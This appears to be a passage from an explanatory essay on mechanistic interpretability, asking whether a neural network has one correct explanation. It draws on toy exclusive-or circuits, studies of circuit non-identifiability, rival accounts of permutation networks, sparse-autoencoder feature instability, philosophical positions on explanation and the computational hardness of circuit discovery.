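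Here, length only limits explanations and is no longer used to score them. ARC noticed that the limit alone does not prevent cheating, because an explanation could simply state the average output. The principle therefore requires one explanation to work for a whole family of questions, with the question chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. A list of all the answers would exceed the limit.

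The other safeguard is that the estimate must be mechanistic, roughly meaning that it follows from the network's structure and does not assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. In ARC's example, a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, but the only available explanation predicts an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be corrected only for the 100 tested inputs, so it would stay very close to 0 until someone explained the pattern. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", so the principle's distinction between explaining and measuring is still informal.

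By May 2026, ARC had launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. The 432-parameter network was still an open challenge when ARC published it, and ARC said matching random sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

This change of measure makes explanations easier to rank, since anyone can compare two estimates by their error and running time without agreeing on a reference class. The new measure does not pick out a single best explanation, because any explanation within the size limit is acceptable if it supports good enough estimates. Two explanations that divide the network differently could both qualify.

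## Can one network have several incompatible explanations?

Explanations of the same network can differ without conflicting. In the small exclusive-or network, h1 counts the ones and h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1. One explanation uses a single variable, the sum of the inputs. Another uses two variables, OR in h1 and AND in h2. On the four inputs, the sum equals OR + AND and determines both, so the two explanations describe the same computation in different terms.

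Other explanations contradict each other. Someone could claim that h1 holds the final answer, with 1 standing for "the inputs differ" and both 0 and 2 standing for "the inputs agree". This claim fits all four ordinary runs of the network, but it conflicts with the claim that h1 holds OR, because a network that had the final answer in h1 would not need h2. An interchange intervention, which copies h1 from one run into another, settles this case in favor of OR. The network's label matches the prediction of the "final answer" explanation on 11 of the 16 pairs of inputs and that of the OR explanation on all 16. In other cases, several explanations may pass every test that researchers apply.

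### Trying every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) searched by brute force for incompatible explanations of the same network. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for each unknown. The model y = a·b·x is not identifiable, because data can determine the product a·b, but a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly as well as a = 6 and b = 1. Méloux and colleagues asked whether, for a fixed set of tests, only one mechanistic explanation passes.

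Méloux and colleagues sort existing research into two strategies. In *where-then-what*, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, as Wang's team did for indirect object identification. Méloux and colleagues test the circuit by its circuit error and the interpretation by its mapping consistency, which measures whether the algorithm's steps line up with what the matching neurons compute. In *what-then-where*, researchers start from an algorithm and search the network for parts that carry its variables, as in distributed alignment search. The test here is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

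The researchers trained very small networks on Boolean functions such as exclusive-or and looked for explanations made of logic gates. At this size, a computer can enumerate every candidate explanation.

In one exclusive-or network, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average. That makes about 45,500 explanations for a network with four possible inputs. The what-then-where strategy, with only two candidate algorithms, gave 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning placements of an algorithm in the network with no unnecessary parts. At least one of the algorithms must therefore fit the network perfectly in 80 or more ways.

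The researchers found more than one valid explanation at every stage. Several circuits had the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network, and one algorithm matched several parts of it. As the hidden layers grew wider, the median of one count of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median of another rose from 8 to 3,700. The problem persisted when the researchers trained networks on several tasks at once, which might have left less room for spare mechanisms. It also persisted when they changed the length of training or added noise. They found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits.

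### What the counts include

Such large numbers do not mean that thousands of explanations contradict one another. We can see how the counts build up by joining the two exclusive-or networks from earlier, the one that counts and the one that takes differences:

output = (h1 − 2·h2) + (g1 + g2)

where g1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

The outputs on the four inputs are 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the labels are still those of exclusive-or. We can keep any subset of the four units and set the others to zero. Six of the 16 subsets give all four labels correctly.

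| Units kept | Outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Could it lose a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | No |
| g1, g2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | No |
| h1, h2, g1 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | Yes |
| h1, h2, g2 | 0, 2, 1, 0 | Yes |
| h2, g1, g2 | 0, 1, 1, −2 | Yes |
| All four | 0, 2, 2, 0 | Yes |

Four of the six circuits are smaller circuits with unneeded units added. The other two share no units and support contradictory accounts. One account is that the network counts the ones in its input, and the other is that nothing in the network that matters for the label counts anything.

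Both accounts fail more demanding tests. If we remove h1 and h2, the rest of the network still gets every label right, so the circuit made of h1 and h2 is incomplete. The same is true of g1 and g2. In an interchange intervention, we copy h1 and h2 from a source run and leave g1 and g2 as they were. If h1 and h2 alone determined the label, it would depend only on the source. It is wrong for the 4 pairs in which the source's inputs agree and the base's differ, so IIA is 75%. In the explanation that passes, the network works out the answer twice, by counting and by taking differences, and outputs 1 if either result is 1. Each rival account describes only one of these computations, and circuit error was too weak a test to show that.

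Counting only circuits that cannot lose a part would exclude many circuits with unnecessary parts, but there are several ways to define this requirement. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four of them using a small exclusive-or network. They differ because parts can cancel out. Suppose a network combines three parts by exclusive-or, and two of them always have the same value. Removing either one changes the answer, but removing both leaves it unchanged. The circuit is therefore minimal if we test removing one part at a time, but not if we test every combination.

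Renaming can also inflate the number of interpretations. We can say that h1 represents OR or "neither input is 1". The same choice for h2 gives four sets of gates for one computation, and six hidden units would give 2^6 = 64. How much of the average of 535.8 comes from renaming depends on which renamings are counted as separate interpretations.

Two binary inputs also provide little evidence, because they allow only four combinations. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so a part that gave random labels would compute exclusive-or one time in 16, and a search through thousands of parts will find some that fit by luck. With ten binary inputs, the chance of a random match would be one in 2^1,024. The digit classifier has many more possible inputs, so this kind of luck is a less convincing explanation for its 3,209 circuits, though many of them may still be padded versions of each other.

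The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many explanations really compete. They show only that the usual tests do not single out one explanation, and two minimal circuits with different accounts would be enough to show that. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests as one response.

### Stricter tests on small networks

A 2026 series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" repeated the search for exclusive-or circuits, then gradually tightened the tests. In its main example, a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, several sets of neurons again got all four labels right, and some of these sets were not contained in one another. The two leading candidates were circuits 34 and 44.

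Both candidates also followed the full network about equally well when the project added noise to the inputs and when it tried values far outside the training range, such as (0,10), for which the ideal answer is 1. In a copy of the network trained almost without noise, circuit 44 did better on noisy inputs than a third circuit, 47, but circuit 47 did better on inputs far from the training data.

Interventions inside the circuits, using activations from the normal range, slightly favoured circuit 34. Most candidates passed the tests that used extreme activations inside the circuits, so these tests revealed little. The candidates probably passed because the neurons' nonlinear function flattens out at large values. All the candidates failed when neurons outside the circuit were set to extreme values, although a circuit that contained everything important should have been unaffected.

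*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, treats the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. The project ran the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then moved activations from one run to the other and calculated four scores:

- **Sufficiency.** With the clean circuit in the corrupted environment, does the clean output return?
- **Necessity.** With the corrupted circuit in the clean environment, does the clean output disappear?
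- **Completeness.** If only the environment is clean, does the network fail to recover the output?
- **Independence.** If only the environment is corrupted, does the output stay the same?

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only circuit 34 ranked highest for completeness and independence, so the candidates differed in the effect of the parts they left out. This is similar to the joined network above, where each circuit works well alone and we can tell it is incomplete only by examining the remaining units.

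"Circuit 34" names a set of neurons, and several choices of connections between them still tied with identical scores. Some of these choices were not subsets of one another, so padding does not explain all of the ties. But a disagreement about a few connections among the same neurons is much smaller than one about which neurons matter. The scores come from only four inputs to a single tiny network, so it's hard to say how often stricter tests would rule out this many candidates.

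Another 2026 study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also trained small networks on Boolean tasks, varying the architecture and training to find which conditions produce many equivalent circuits. Two ways of encouraging sparse networks, a penalty on large weights and orthogonalization, were only weakly related to uniqueness. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in agreement with Méloux and colleagues. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. As tasks got simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with more redundant circuits. This suggests that a network can have many circuits but only one underlying causal pathway from input to output.

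### Rival circuits in language models

Similar results exist for language models as well as small Boolean networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched for several circuits for the same task, penalising each new one for overlapping with those already found. On a range of common benchmark tasks, it found circuits that shared little structure but were each faithful, sparse and complete. Requiring completeness therefore did not rule out these circuits, although it ruled out both rivals in the joined exclusive-or network.

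They also found a sub-network with only three connections, none of which was indispensable on its own. They attribute this to the model spreading its computation over many overlapping directions in activation space, which they argue naturally allows many sparse circuits with little in common. If so, looking for a single circuit for a task could be a mistake, because each circuit would be a small sample of a dense mechanism.

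Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would produce the same explanation if they used the same tool on the same model with different defensible settings. The question has practical importance because European law requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task and varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, what to replace activations with and how to score the result. Every setting came from a published implementation, and he fixed the plan before running the main analysis.

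The plan allowed 18,480 combinations. One of the search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its own threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how many components take part. Mahale then measured how often two randomly chosen analyses disagree:

flip rate = 1 − sum over claims of n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

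Here n is the number of analyses that led to a given claim and N is the total number of analyses. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is in many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in a few components, mainly in late layers. These claims contradict each other, so they are not the same explanation at different levels of detail.

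| What the two analyses have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Only the model and the task | 73.2% |
| The same ablation method | 70.1% |
| The same search method | 70.2% |
| The same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| The same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Circuit size makes the biggest difference, but it results from the analysis and analysts don't choose it directly. The circuits agree with one another more than random circuits of the same size do, so they carry some information about the model. The 27.5% figure also combines very different results. The analyses that produced circuits of 5,000 or more connections all led to the same claim, while 45% of the pairs of 10-connection circuits disagreed.

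The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, and Mahale tested this objection by checking whether his circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of them, but circuits that make mistakes independently agree quite often by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

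kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Across Mahale's circuits it was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This shows that the circuits do not fail on the same examples, but it is weaker evidence that they are different good explanations. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a circuit that is right about half the time when choosing between two names has not reproduced the behaviour. The analyses also used different metrics and thresholds, while non-identifiability concerns explanations that pass the *same* tests. The comparison with a fixed metric comes closer to that, and its 59.4% disagreement rate is still high. Mahale stresses that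 he studied one model and one task, and that losing more than half of the analyses left an uneven mix of metrics. His result is strong evidence that current methods give unstable answers, and somewhat weaker evidence that the model has several explanations.

### Two accounts of how networks multiply permutations

Researchers have also published rival explanations of the same kind of network, one that learned to combine permutations of five items. A permutation is a way of reordering the items, and doing one reordering after another gives a third. The 120 possible permutations form a group called S5. The network reads two permutations, passes them through one hidden layer and must output the combined permutation.

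Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
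3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the score is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)).

In their main S5 network, only two representations mattered. The sign representation is a single number that records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4×4 matrix. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and the loss on unseen examples fell by 70% when the researchers kept only that part of the scores. The network's input and output tables had rank 17 out of a possible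 120, which matches the 16 entries of a standard matrix plus the single sign number.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a completely different conclusion. They found that the total input to almost every hidden unit, before its nonlinear step, took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, here a set of permutations with something in common, such as all those that send item 5 to place 1.

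In their account, a hidden unit adds two numbers. One depends only on the place k where the permutation applied first puts a particular item. The other depends only on which place k the permutation applied second moves to a particular target. For one of their examples, the numbers are:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the permutation applied first | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
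| Number from the permutation applied second | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first permutation puts the item in place 2 and the second moves place 2 to the target, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. Any mismatch gives a nonzero total. One unit responds to positive totals and another to negative ones, so both are off exactly when the item ends up at the target. Five items and five targets give 25 combinations, which together identify the composed permutation without any matrix multiplication.

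Stander and colleagues write that it took extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations diverged. This was hard partly because some of the strongest evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. We can write any permutation as a 5×5 table with a 1 in row i and column j if it sends item j to place i. The standard representation is this table with its constant part removed. The numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 add up to zero, and which one a permutation gets depends only on one row or column of its table, so they are weighted sums of the standard representation's entries. Input tables built from cosets of this kind would therefore look like ones built from that representation.

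The two accounts also give matching scores, at least in an idealised version. The trace for the standard representation equals the number of items that c and the right answer send to the same place, minus 1. For the coset account, suppose that each pair of coset units gives 0 if the item reaches the target and 1 otherwise, and that c loses a point for each of the five items that does not end up where c would put it. The score for c is then the number of matches minus 5. The two scores differ only by a constant, which does not affect the network's choice, so researchers have to examine the hidden units to tell the accounts apart.

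In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did this and proposed a third account that keeps parts of both. In their account, the units do use the representation's matrices, but only through how those matrices permute a small set of vectors. The standard representation has such a set of five vectors, one for each item. A quantity that depends only on where a matrix sends one of these vectors can take at most five values, one for each coset, which explains the pattern that Stander and colleagues observed.

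Wu and colleagues then converted the explanations into proofs of accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on S5, using a calculation about three times faster than checking every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, the proof may be too loose or the explanation may not fit.

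Two teams each had substantial evidence, including from interventions, for explanations that looked incompatible. For at least many of the networks, a more detailed explanation later resolved the dispute by showing what each team had got right. This suggests that rival explanations can sometimes be reconciled. Doing so took more than a year and a new kind of test, even though the networks had only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task.

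### Different lists of features

Researchers who agree on a method may still disagree about which units to use in an explanation. For large language models, the units are often features learned by a sparse autoencoder, and the researcher chooses how many features it has. Some hoped that these features would approach a canonical set, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be split further.

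Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this hope in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some replaced similar features that the smaller one already had. Others improved its reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. But many features in larger autoencoders can be split into simpler ones, which the researchers showed by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. For example, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

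These lists differ mostly in their level of detail, as do the sum and the OR/AND pair in the small network. An explanation that mentions "Einstein" does not contradict one that mentions a famous German scientist. But if small lists are incomplete and large ones contain compounds, no size gives the correct set of units. In that case, the size a researcher chooses will affect how many steps an explanation seems to have.

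Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose removed this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders of the same size on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. An older type, which penalises the total size of the activations, was more stable across seeds than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

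The remaining 70% need not contradict each other. If the model had about 440,000 features and each autoencoder found 131,000 of them at random, the two would share about 30% of their features and both could be correct. But nobody knows the total, and training does not pick features at random. Alternatively, the two autoencoders may divide the same activations differently, so that an explanation in one set of features has no simple translation into the other. The overlap alone does not distinguish these possibilities. One test is whether features found under only one seed improve the other autoencoder's reconstruction when added to it, as some features from larger autoencoders did in the experiments by Leask and colleagues.

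## Is there one correct explanation?

The competing accounts of the permutation networks are partly compatible, and the autoencoders that share 30% of their features may provide different descriptions of the same activations. We have to decide when two explanations count as the same before we can ask whether a network has one correct explanation.

### What uniqueness would mean

A network has a unique objective explanation if every investigator who applies the same standards to it must reach that explanation, whatever they guessed at the start. The standards include the inputs, the tests, the scores an explanation needs and the forms it may take. If exactly one explanation meets these standards, it is unique. If several meet them and are all equivalent under a relation chosen in advance, the explanation is unique up to equivalence.

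Statisticians often accept uniqueness up to equivalence. In the model y = a·b·x, all pairs of a and b that fit the data differ only by a scaling that leaves their product unchanged, so a and b are identifiable up to scaling. For networks, we need at least an equivalence that ignores renaming. Otherwise "h1 holds OR" and "h1 holds 'neither input is 1'" would count as different explanations of the small exclusive-or network.

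The equivalence must not be too loose, however. Sun and Toneva, who call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations, consider a looser rule under which two networks are equivalent whenever some simplified description of one translates into some simplified description of the other. The network that counts ones and the network that takes differences would then be equivalent, because both simplify to "read the inputs and give their exclusive-or". So would any two networks with the same outputs, which means that equivalence under this rule shows only that networks behave alike. Sun and Toneva conclude that a comparison must fix the level of detail. One circuit can then have several interpretations, one at each level, and they regard this as necessary for comparing interpretations at all. So there could be at most one correct explanation per level.

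### Realism

Realists hold that a network has a causal structure regardless of what anyone thinks, and that explanations get this structure right or wrong. The philosopher Carl Craver defends a strong version, the ontic view, in which the explanation of a phenomenon is the mechanism itself, and texts and diagrams only describe it. On this view, people choose which phenomenon to ask about, but the causal structure determines which parts contribute to it. Craver's test for whether a part contributes is mutual manipulability, which means that changing the part should change the behaviour and triggering the behaviour should change the part. In the small network, h2 counts as a component of the mechanism because setting it to zero changes the label for (1,1), and giving the network (1,1) turns it on.

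Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply realism to neural networks. They claim that a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. It consists of the network's computations over its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own.

They support this with the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice:

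1. A network that predicts new data very well would be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. It therefore contains an ur-explanation.
2. A researcher's explanation that predicts the activations at every layer, and survives interventions, would be a miracle if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because some methods produce plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper lists many interpretability methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with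 random weights, including circuit discovery and searches for causal abstractions. When a method does this, its success on a trained network does not show that its explanation is correct. Researchers can easily check for this problem by repeating the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves recommend significance tests for circuits, and they warn that the thresholds used in practice may be much too lenient.

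Even a strict test would not show that the explanation is unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they argue for uniqueness in an appendix, but the appendix only states it as a conclusion. The no-miracles argument gives a reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, but two different explanations can both be roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose a metric for precision. This is consistent with realism if there is one mechanism with many good descriptions, but then the explanations that researchers write are not unique.

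Realists benefit from the fact that a network, unlike a brain, is completely open to inspection. Neuroscientists may disagree because of noise or a cell that nobody recorded, but people who disagree about what happens if h1 takes the value 2 on the input (1,0) can run the network and see. Complete access lets people check every claim of this kind. It doesn't identify one level of description as the network's own, though, because a full record of the activations is compatible with every correct description of them.

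### Pragmatism

Pragmatists begin with the question being asked. Bas van Fraassen holds that an explanation answers a why-question that includes a contrast, such as why the label is 0 rather than 1. A question about the small network's exact output therefore needs a different answer from a question about its label. Peter Achinstein treats explaining as something a person does to make a subject understandable to an audience, so an explanation that is good for an engineer may be bad for a judge. James Woodward holds that an explanation should tell us what would have happened if things had been different. He is only partly a pragmatist, because he thinks the answers to such questions are objective facts about causes.

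*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sums up the pragmatic tradition as the view that two theories with identical predictions and interventions are equivalent, even if they describe reality differently. The paper proposes a matching form of identifiability. We would ask which changes leave the representation the same and which questions about interventions we can use it to answer, instead of whether a method has recovered the network's true internal coordinates.

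Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety goals and give measurable results. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave one reason for the change. When Anthropic researchers studied whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, the simple method of adding a vector to its activations worked better than more complex ones. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its findings by whether they lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, though they do not want to play down exploratory work.

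These statements concern what researchers should work on. Someone could agree with all of them and still think that each network has one true mechanism that is impractical to find. They are evidence that some researchers have changed their priorities, but not that explanations are only tools.

The main practical objection is that researchers may pursue useful results at the expense of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that work on a network's internals has to compete on the same metric with methods that ignore the internals and need fewer resources. Researchers then continue whatever work scores well, whether or not anyone has learned how the network functions. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. *Causality is Key* also warns that pragmatism can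 become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy proxies.

There is also the philosophical objection that a false explanation can be useful. If the small network rarely receives (1,1), the explanation "it computes inclusive *or*" predicts its outputs very well but is still wrong. A pragmatist can reply that someone who needs to know about (1,1) is asking a wider question, which this explanation fails to answer.

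With complete access to a network, a pragmatist can ask about every intervention on every activation. An explanation that answered all these questions correctly would capture the causal structure that realists care about. Van Fraassen held that a good theory only has to be right about what we can observe. If recorded activations count as observations, that standard covers every step of a network's computation. Pragmatists and realists would still disagree about explanations that answer only a narrower question. A pragmatist would consider such an explanation complete, while a realist would consider it one part of the truth.

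### Pluralism

Pluralists accept several explanations of the same network. Williams and colleagues criticise the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", which assumes that a complex system has one natural division into parts. Mechanisms are nested inside one another, and in their view no level is more real or more mechanistic than the rest. They therefore want researchers to judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

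*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the best unit for a causal explanation depends on the goals of the study. It compares units such as whole layers, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions in activation space. Neurons are easy to find and test one by one, but they often lack a clear meaning. Directions can be easier to interpret, but finding them requires an extra tool such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

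Pluralism should not admit every explanation, because explanations at different levels still have to fit together. In the small network, "h1 holds OR" is a coarser version of "h1 holds the count", since merging the counts 1 and 2 gives OR. "h1 holds the final answer" is not a coarser version of any correct account, and interventions refute it. Pluralism also does not settle disputes between explanations at the same level. The teams that studied permutation networks disagreed about what the same hidden units were doing, and telling them that explanations at different levels can be legitimate would not have helped.

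Pluralism is easier to defend for neural networks than in other sciences, because researchers have complete access to the network and can run interventions to test whether one explanation is an abstraction of another. Physicists, by contrast, do not know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this comparison to warn that detailed explanations of a network may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. If so, we might have correct explanations at two levels and be unable to connect them.

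### Scepticism

Sceptics argue that the evidence does not settle which explanation is correct, because two incompatible explanations may fit everything we could ever observe. A standard example from physics is classical mechanics, which has two main formulations. Both can describe a ball of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting point.

- The Lagrangian form describes the ball by its position x and velocity v. It starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, ½mv² − ½kx², and gives the equation m·dv/dt = −kx.
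- The Hamiltonian form describes the ball by its position x and momentum p. It starts from the total energy, p²/(2m) + ½kx², and gives two equations, dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx.

Substituting p = mv turns one form into the other, so they predict the same motion from every starting point. Many physicists treat them as two ways of writing one theory, but others see a real difference. The philosopher Jill North, for example, argues that the Hamiltonian form is preferable because it attributes less structure to the world.

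We can build a similar pair for the small network. Instead of h1 and h2, describe the hidden layer by their sum and difference:

u = h1 + h2

v = h1 − h2

output = −½·u + 1½·v

On the four inputs, u is 0, 1, 1 and 3, and v is 0, 1, 1 and 1. Each pair of values of h1 and h2 corresponds to exactly one pair of values of u and v, so the two descriptions agree about every possible intervention on the layer but differ in their basic variables. In the new description, the layer computes OR exactly, as v, although no single unit computes it.

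A realist can reply that the network applies its nonlinear step to h1 and h2 separately, so these are the quantities it actually produces. This is a good reason to prefer them here, but it is less helpful in a transformer, where each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. If we ignore the normalisation steps, we can rotate the coordinates of that total and adjust the weights to match without changing any output, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates. A realist would have to show that training has made some directions special, and the evidence for that comes from the methods in dispute.

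Most of the support that sceptics seem to get from Méloux and colleagues' thousands of valid explanations depends on weak tests. Complete access to the network removes much of the rest. A sceptic in physics can say that two theories agree on everything observable and differ about something hidden, but none of a network's arithmetic is hidden. Once we know the outcome of every intervention, the explanation using h1 and h2 differs from the one using u and v only in how it describes the facts. Doubt about the facts remains reasonable mainly for large networks, where nobody can run every intervention on every input.

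### Missing evidence and missing standards

Sceptics and realists often misunderstand each other because two kinds of disagreement look alike. In the first, the explanations make different predictions, but nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. In the second, we already have all the evidence but have not decided what we want to explain. Both kinds occur in the small network.

| Two claims | What would decide between them |
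|---|---|
| It computes exclusive-or of non-zero inputs; it checks whether the sum is between 0.5 and 1.5 | Evidence: run (2,0) |
| h1 holds the final answer; h1 holds OR | Evidence: swap h1 between runs |
| h1 holds OR; h1 holds the count | A standard: explain the label or the output number? |
| h1 and h2 are the variables; u and v are the variables | A standard: must each variable sit in one unit? |
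| h1 holds OR; h1 holds "neither input is 1" | Nothing: the claims differ only in name |

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives a realistic example of missing evidence. A translation model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Both interpretations are equally reproducible, so repeating the analysis does not help. They make different predictions about unfamiliar data, and only testing those predictions can show which interpretation justifies an intervention on the model. Mueller and colleagues similarly ask whether a model that refuses a request has detected toxicity or only the mention of a demographic group. One of these explanations is right, and which one it is affects how the model will behave in new situations.

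*The Dead Salmons* separates two sources of ambiguity that need different remedies. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the same data, as when several classifiers can read a property from a layer equally well. The paper's remedy is to restrict the explanations we allow, for example to simple or minimal ones. Overdetermination means that the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as in the exclusive-or network that computes its answer both by counting and by taking differences. In that case we need to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

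Unlike the second remedy, which supplies evidence, the first sets a standard that itself needs defending. If we accept only minimal explanations, we may end up with just one, but that doesn't show that the network works in the minimal way. The paper notes that people choose between equally good explanations using assumptions they rarely check.

It also proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network and declare three things: the questions it should answer and how much weight each has, the forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. For the claims about h1, suppose that a share w of the questions are about the output number after h1 is swapped between two runs, and the rest are about the label. The count answers every question correctly. OR is always right about the label but wrong about the output number in 6 of 16 swaps, so its error rate is 0.375·w.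 The two claims tie if w = 0, and the count has the lower error rate if w is above zero. If we allow only variables with two values, however, the count is not a candidate. Researchers who declare the same three things will rank the two claims the same way, while those who don't may disagree without either being wrong about the network.

Whether there is only one correct explanation then becomes a mathematical question, and the answer varies from case to case. The paper takes a pragmatic view and leaves it to future research to work out which sets of questions determine a single explanation.

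### The best explanation may be too hard to find

Suppose that we have settled the standards and that exactly one explanation is best. We may still be unable to find it. Consider a network with six possible inputs and three hidden units, which outputs 1 if at least one unit is active:

- unit A is active on inputs 1, 2 and 3;
- unit B is active on inputs 4, 5 and 6;
- unit C is active on inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5.

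The network outputs 1 on all six inputs. The smallest circuit that does the same consists of A and B, and no other pair works. But a search that adds the most useful unit at each step ends up with all three units. It starts with C, which covers four inputs, and then has to add both A and B to cover inputs 1 and 6. Removing unnecessary units afterwards would fix this case, but not every case.

Finding the smallest circuit here is an instance of the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item. We can also turn every set cover problem into a network like this one, so an efficient method that always found the smallest circuit would solve set cover too. Set cover is NP-hard, so no such method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Guaranteeing a set cover within any fixed multiple of the smallest is also NP-hard.

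Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define many versions of the circuit-finding problem for simple layered networks and prove that many of them are intractable, some even to approximate. They also identify more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported that the difficulty remains even without the other obstacles that researchers face.

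These results are compatible with there being a best explanation. In the example, there is a unique best circuit, and checking it takes only six runs. But the results show that complete access to a network is not enough to guarantee that we can find its best explanation, because we can run any experiment we choose but may not be able to run all the experiments we need. Researchers who use different shortcuts to search for a circuit can also get different results even when one circuit is best, so disagreement between search methods is not in itself evidence that the network has several equally good explanations.

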